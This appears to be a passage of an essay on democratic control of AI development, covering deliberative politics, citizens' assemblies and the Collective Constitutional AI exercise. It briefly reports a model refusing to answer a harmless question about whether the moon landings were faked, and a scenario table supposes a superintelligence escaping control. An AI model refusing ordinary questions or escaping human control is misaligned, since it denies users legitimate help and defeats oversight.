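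Ćirković is right that every desirable future requires humanity to survive, but this supports less than he claims. Every desirable future also requires food, and that doesn't mean agronomists should govern. People who agree that humanity must survive can disagree about how likely each danger is, what to give up to reduce it and whom to trust with the necessary powers. Ćirković takes supervolcanoes, engineered pandemics and runaway climate change seriously but dismisses much of the alarm about AI as unsupported and dangerous, so he and Yudkowsky want different policies even though they agree that humanity must survive.

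Asteroid defence shows how a democracy can deal with an existential risk. In 2005 the United States Congress instructed NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Elected representatives funded both without endorsing anyone's vision of the far future. Who decides still matters, because, as Carl Sagan warned in the 1990s, anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

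A supporter of Ćirković could answer that voters are sometimes too slow to decide in an emergency, such as when a ship is sinking. Democracies do delegate such decisions to captains and fire brigades, but they do so beforehand, by law, and they can hold an inquiry afterwards. The founders of the AI companies had no such authority when they decided it was better to build a dangerous machine themselves than to let someone else build it.

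His best sentence is also an argument against a plan of that kind. If extinction is terrible partly because it ends all further choices, then it is also bad for a small group to make an irreversible choice, even if everyone survives. Ćirković comes close to this point when he discusses another critic of transhumanism, who had written that its followers barely understand mankind. Ćirković asks who "is invited to speak on behalf of humanity" and finds it parochial that the critic's own circle should do so. Becker could ask the futurists the same question.

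## Deliberative politics as the alternative

Carrico would answer that nobody can speak on behalf of humanity, so the people a technology affects need a say in it themselves. He wants people to argue over particular technologies as they appear, with help from public science and under laws that elected representatives have passed, and he does not offer a better forecast than the futurists'.

### Deliberative development

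Carrico set out this programme under the name "deliberative development" in a text on the website of IEET, the institute Hughes directs. P2P Foundation's *Dale Carrico on deliberative development* traces the text to a July 2006 blog post, when he still called his politics technoprogressive.

Much of the programme is ordinary administration. Governments would fund open research generously, and scientifically trained officials would assess risks, costs and benefits for the representatives who regulate and fund research. Carrico cheerfully accepts that this means more committees, inspection tours, licensing standards and public hearings. He also wants citizens to sit on juries about particular technological developments and to testify about the burdens a technology places on them. To prepare people for this, he would give everyone a grant for lifelong education and access to the internet, widen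 the right to reuse published knowledge, and perhaps set a legal standard for what may be called news.

Carrico keeps a role for experts, using the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin's distinction between being an authority and being in authority. A toxicologist is an authority on a poison, but that doesn't entitle her to decide whether a factory may use it. Carrico considers expert advice democratic as long as experts answer to elected representatives and voters can punish those representatives for how they use the advice.

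In the older text that the P2P Foundation reproduced, he says many thousands of people already practise this kind of politics. They defend science teaching against creationists, campaign to fund safe gene therapies and push for renewable energy, and in his view they don't need to join a futurist movement to do so.

Under the programme, officials who could define "news" could also use the definition against critics of a technology. Carrico also doesn't explain whose decision stands when a citizens' jury and a parliament disagree. He would probably reply that this is a matter for experiment.

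Piecemeal struggle also suits technologies that arrive gradually. Nurses, patients and insurers can fight over each program a hospital buys. But a company that trains a superintelligence might take the decisive step inside its own data centre, before anyone outside has anything to fight over. Carrico's licensing standards could deal with this only if legislators required a licence to train such a system, not just to sell it.

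### Lasting disagreement and reasoned agreement

Advocates of deliberation disagree about what it is for. Carrico follows Arendt, whose idea of natality implies that people will keep starting things nobody expected. He expects them to keep disagreeing too. Scientists work towards consensus by testing claims, but he thinks public disagreement in politics is a sign that people still have power.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks people discuss a question in order to agree. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a practical discussion. In such a discussion, nobody with something relevant to contribute may be left out, everyone must have the same chance to speak, and nobody may lie or threaten, so that people yield only to the better argument. He knew that real parliaments run out of time,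 so in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he treated a majority vote as a pause in the argument. The losers accept the result because they can reopen the argument later and try to win.

Habermas built on Arendt's idea of power, but in a 1977 essay he complained that she gave people no way to tell a reasonable agreement from a shared illusion. Arendt had already given a kind of answer in her essay "Truth and Politics", where she warned that people who claim to possess the truth have no reason to keep debating.

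If 60 per cent of voters in a national referendum chose to build a superintelligence, Habermas would look beyond the percentage. He would ask whether voters had heard the arguments, whether companies had misled them, and whether people abroad who share the risk could have accepted the reasons. If the answers were satisfactory, the decision to build could be legitimate. Arendt traced legitimacy to the moment when people come together and agree to be bound by common institutions. Someone who follows her would ask whether the voters acted through such institutions and whether the losing side could still organise. On Carrico's reading, such a person should worry more about an uncontested unanimous vote than about a close one.

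The two approaches agree on this decision more than their theories suggest, because it may be irreversible. Habermas accepts majority rule because the losing side can reopen the argument later, but the losing 40 per cent could never do so if the machine cannot be controlled. On Arendt's view, such a machine could end people's ability to begin anything new together. A ban is easier to justify on both accounts because a later majority can repeal it, although repeal would come too late for people who die waiting for a treatment that AI might have found. Habermas's account also counts against Yudkowsky's plan to have a machine work out what humanity would want, because Habermas requires people to actually hold the discussion.

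### Futurists who wanted to ask the public

Some futurists had looked for democratic methods long before Carrico accused the profession of handing people a finished Future. Toffler ended *Future Shock* (1970) with a call for "anticipatory democracy". He thought technocratic planners had too narrow an idea of what people wanted, and proposed "social future assemblies" in which citizens would debate their goals for the coming decades. Technical staff would work out what each goal might cost. In 1974 Governor Daniel Evans of Washington State began a similar programme, in which residents compared alternative futures for the state at conferences and in surveys. The programme lost its sponsor when Evans left office in 1977.

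Jungk ran "future workshops" from the 1960s and described the method in a 1981 book with Norbert Müllert. In a workshop about AI in a local hospital, participants might start by writing down their complaints, for example that no one can explain why the software refused a patient. They would then turn the complaints into wishes, and the facilitator would forbid anyone to object that a wish is impossible. Finally, they would look for the money, allies and legal powers they need, and choose a project to begin.

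Jungk complained that a small elite was colonising the future, which is close to Carrico's charge. He also campaigned against nuclear power, and workshop participants could decide to oppose a technology outright. But they had no authority over anyone else, and most came because they already cared about the subject. Both are common weaknesses of public participation, and later organisers tried to fix them by choosing participants more carefully and by working for a parliament.

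### The Danish consensus conferences

The Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 the Board held its first consensus conference, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. For later conferences, the Board invited a random sample of residents to apply and chose about fourteen applicants who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and region. It excluded anyone with a professional stake in the subject.

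The panel spent two weekends learning the basics and writing the questions it wanted answered. It also helped choose the experts. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answered the questions and the panel cross-examined them. The panel then wrote a report and tried to reach agreement. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but could not change its conclusions. On the last day, the panel presented the report to politicians and journalists.

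Panels could reject a technology, and politicians sometimes followed their advice. After the 1987 conference, parliament excluded genetic engineering of animals from its first biotechnology research programme. After a conference on irradiated food in 1989, it declined to allow irradiation of anything except dried spices. Many Danish politicians were already uneasy about both technologies, so the panels may only have strengthened their resolve. Parliament was also free to ignore the panels. It withdrew the Board's public status in 2012, and the Board has continued as a private foundation.

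A government can disregard what a citizens' assembly recommends, as happened in France. In 2019 and 2020, a convention of 150 citizens drawn by lot worked on climate policy, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". One proposal was a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until their effects on health and the climate had been assessed. But in September 2020 Macron treated the matter as settled. He told a gathering of technology entrepreneurs that France would adopt 5G, and he mocked critics as people who wanted to go back to the oil lamp.

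Chilvers and Kearnes (2019), in *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, conclude that efforts to involve the public have often failed to raise trust or make innovation more responsive. They blame the assumption that a public with ready-made opinions already exists and organisers only have to collect those opinions. The Danish and French cases also suggest a simpler explanation, that participants could not make the government reply.

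### Four days in Lausanne

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking regions. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them said they could attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of the volunteers by weighted lottery, in which a person's chances depended on how much the group needed someone of their age, sex, education or political outlook.

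Only about one in forty of the people who received a letter volunteered. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The lottery corrected the difference in education, since 37.5 per cent of the final group had been to university, compared with 44 per cent of all respondents. It only slightly reduced the political difference.

The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, participants agreed on rules for discussion, heard a lecture on how AI works and questioned two members of parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and voted on a list of concerns, which they grouped into eight clusters. They cut these to five issues on the third day. On the last day, small groups drafted proposals, and everyone debated the wording as it changed on a large screen.

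The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans and an independent body to audit companies. The participants also asked that everyone remain free not to use AI. A jury of 24 people in Ireland had taken a similar position on AI in healthcare in 2024. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jurors wanted strong legislation but also called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland".

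The Lausanne participants chose their own issues, so they could have proposed a ban on superintelligence. In the questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents had been very worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly wanted to limit how far AI systems can decide things on their own, but none of its proposals was about whether anyone should build the most powerful ones. Perhaps the participants thought Switzerland could do little about that, or perhaps four days of talks on sovereignty, research and regulation left them thinking mainly about how to live with AI. Their proposals were advisory, and the EPFL AI Center calls them a working basis for further debate.

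### Writing rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public influence a model directly. They used Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a company writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the company trains its chatbot on those choices.

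For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", participants voted on short statements, starting with 21 examples from the organisers, and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers later removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands they considered irrelevant or impossible, which left 275 statements.

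Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed, and kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.72, just below the threshold.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but calls it a kind of rule by the majority. That isn't quite right, because the method protected the minority by leaving out whatever the two groups disagreed about. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so a statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one would have had about 75 per cent support overall but a score of only 0.30. The method excluded both a statement that put the common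 good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

This produced a constitution with few controversial principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as when a helpful answer might be harmful. Resolving those conflicts is the part that most resembles politics, and the public had no say in it.

The resulting principles overlapped by about half with the constitution Anthropic had written. They put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also explained why the moon landings were real when asked if they were faked, while the other model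 refused to answer. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports no significant difference in how harmless people found the two models, whereas the later paper reports a barely significant one.

Little of this reached Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it. Anthropic invites feedback from readers, but that gives them less influence than the participants had in 2023, when a vote determined the text.

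Participants in that exercise could shape the chatbot but not refuse it. The organisers removed even a suggestion about who should be allowed to use AI, because it did not concern the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask for public input on how companies are governed, and that their work could distract from that question. The participants also never talked to one another, although Anthropic calls the process deliberation. Habermas would object that they exchanged no reasons, and Arendt that a thousand people answering on their own screens were hardly acting together.

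### Too slow, too technical

The most common complaint about assemblies is that AI moves faster than they do. The meetings themselves don't take long (the Swiss participants needed four days in a single month), but getting politicians to call an assembly and respond to it takes much longer. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*) and was recommending it again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Belgium's government, by contrast, convened a panel on AI in 2024, chosen by lot, that met over three weekends (report on the Missions Publiques website).

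Even a successful citizens' assembly can take longer than AI companies are likely to wait. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens began discussing abortion in late 2016 and recommended removing the constitutional ban. Voters approved the change in May 2018, about a year and a half after the discussions began.

The best reply to the objection that deliberation is too slow is that citizens can decide in advance what should happen if a model fails a certain test, rather than respond to each new model. A regulator can then act the same day. Slowness also matters less if the law forbids superintelligence until the public supports it, as the signatories of the 2025 statement want, because companies then have to wait. Neither answer helps if a company takes the decisive step before the first assembly has met.

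Other critics doubt that ordinary people can understand the questions. The Lausanne proposals give this doubt some support. Participants wanted a label guaranteeing that a person had made a work, and suggested using a digital signature as proof. A signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the signer wrote it or copied it from a chatbot. An engineer in the discussion could have pointed this out, and a Danish panel would have received that kind of factual correction before it published.

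Carrico adopts Arendt's view that the significance of a scientific achievement is not a scientific question, and that scientists help answer it as citizens. This view suits superintelligence well because experts disagree about the danger. Suppose some put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent and others at 20 per cent, and a panel of citizens would accept no more than 0.1 per cent. The panel can say no without finding out which experts are right, because both estimates exceed its limit. If it would accept 5 per cent, though, its answer depends on which experts are right, and citizens are badly placed to settle that.

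### Whose assembly, and whose agenda

No existing public body represents everyone whom a superintelligence would affect. The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, lists several ways to consult people around the world, including linking local dialogues and adding AI as a topic to deliberations on other subjects. A worldwide lottery has a precedent in the Global Assembly. Before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, its organisers picked 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas a higher chance, and local groups recruited participants there. The assembly produced a declaration, but no government had to act on it.

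A national assembly doesn't represent everyone affected by its decision to allow or forbid a dangerous machine. But a company's board of directors represents far fewer people, so this objection counts at least as much against leaving the decision to companies. It also counts more against allowing the machine than against forbidding it, because a country that allows it exposes the whole world to the risk, while one that forbids it mainly limits what its own companies may do. Foreigners could still lose something from a ban, such as a cheap medicine that those companies would have developed. No assembly can include future generations, though its members can be asked to consider them.

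Majorities also make bad decisions. In 1959 two thirds of Swiss voters, all of them men, refused to give women the vote in national elections. Voters were able to reverse this in 1971 because the mistake had left the voting system intact. Discussion doesn't always lead to better decisions either. In an experiment published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people from a liberal and a conservative city in Colorado discuss climate change and other disputed issues. They grouped the participants by city, and most groups became more extreme after talking. Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to avoid this by mixing people with different opinions and using trained facilitators.

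The people who run an assembly can steer it without meaning to. The EPFL AI Center organised and hosted the Lausanne assembly and helped to pay for it, and one of its professors gave the opening lecture. Participants then asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example. By the end they also viewed AI more favourably. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, and they rated the EPFL team as highly neutral. But without a comparable group that heard different speakers, nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from the organisers' influence. A safer design would let critics and supporters of AI choose equal numbers of speakers, and would put "do not build it" on the agenda from the start.

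Support for assemblies extends beyond organisers with a stake in the answer. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a one-day stakeholder meeting in 2026 led to a call for one. Governments can also use an assembly to put off a decision or to share the blame for it. This would be harder if they committed to answering each proposal publicly by a fixed date, with reasons for every refusal.

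### Forecasts that leave options open

Deliberation still involves forecasting. Carrico himself wants officials to "anticipate and document" how developments would affect different groups. People who refuse to look ahead can only regulate what companies have already built. But the kind of forecast people use affects which decisions they notice.

*The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy?* (2020) describes a tension between regulators, who often treat technological progress as a single path and ask how to manage its risks, and critics, who want a public discussion of which path to take. Its cases include European rules on genetically modified crops. A forecast of how many jobs AI will destroy by 2035 fits the regulators' approach, because it leaves readers to decide only how to reduce the harm.

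Conditional scenarios are better suited to an assembly if their writers state the assumptions. For superintelligence, a very simple set might look like this:

| Scenario | Assumption to examine | What people could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Governments add no limits | Safety methods keep pace with the models | Very little, if a superintelligence escapes control |
| Governments license the largest training runs | Regulators can recognise a dangerous model in time | The terms of the licence |
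| The main powers ban superintelligence | Inspectors can find hidden data centres | The ban itself, which they could repeal |

Participants who doubt an assumption can ask what happens without it. Forecasters who disagree can each put a probability on the same row, and the assembly can see whether their disagreement affects the choice. An overall probability helps the assembly judge urgency, but it learns much more from separate probabilities for each row.

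Carrico's objection that scenarios are a menu from established actors still has force, because whoever writes the scenarios decides what to leave out. South Africans found a partial answer during the negotiations that ended apartheid. In 1991 and 1992, 22 people from opposing parties, trade unions, universities and business met at Mont Fleur, near Stellenbosch, and wrote four stories about the next ten years. In one, the government refused to negotiate. In another, a popular new government spent so fast that it wrecked the economy. The participants published the stories in newspapers and discussed them with groups around the country.

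The people who wrote the Mont Fleur scenarios disagreed about politics, and they would have to live in whatever future came about. But they called the story of overspending "Icarus" and the story with a happy ending "Flight of the Flamingos", and the names made it clear which future readers were supposed to prefer. Citizens who wanted a government to spend heavily on the poor would have needed the chance to write a fifth story, in which such spending worked.
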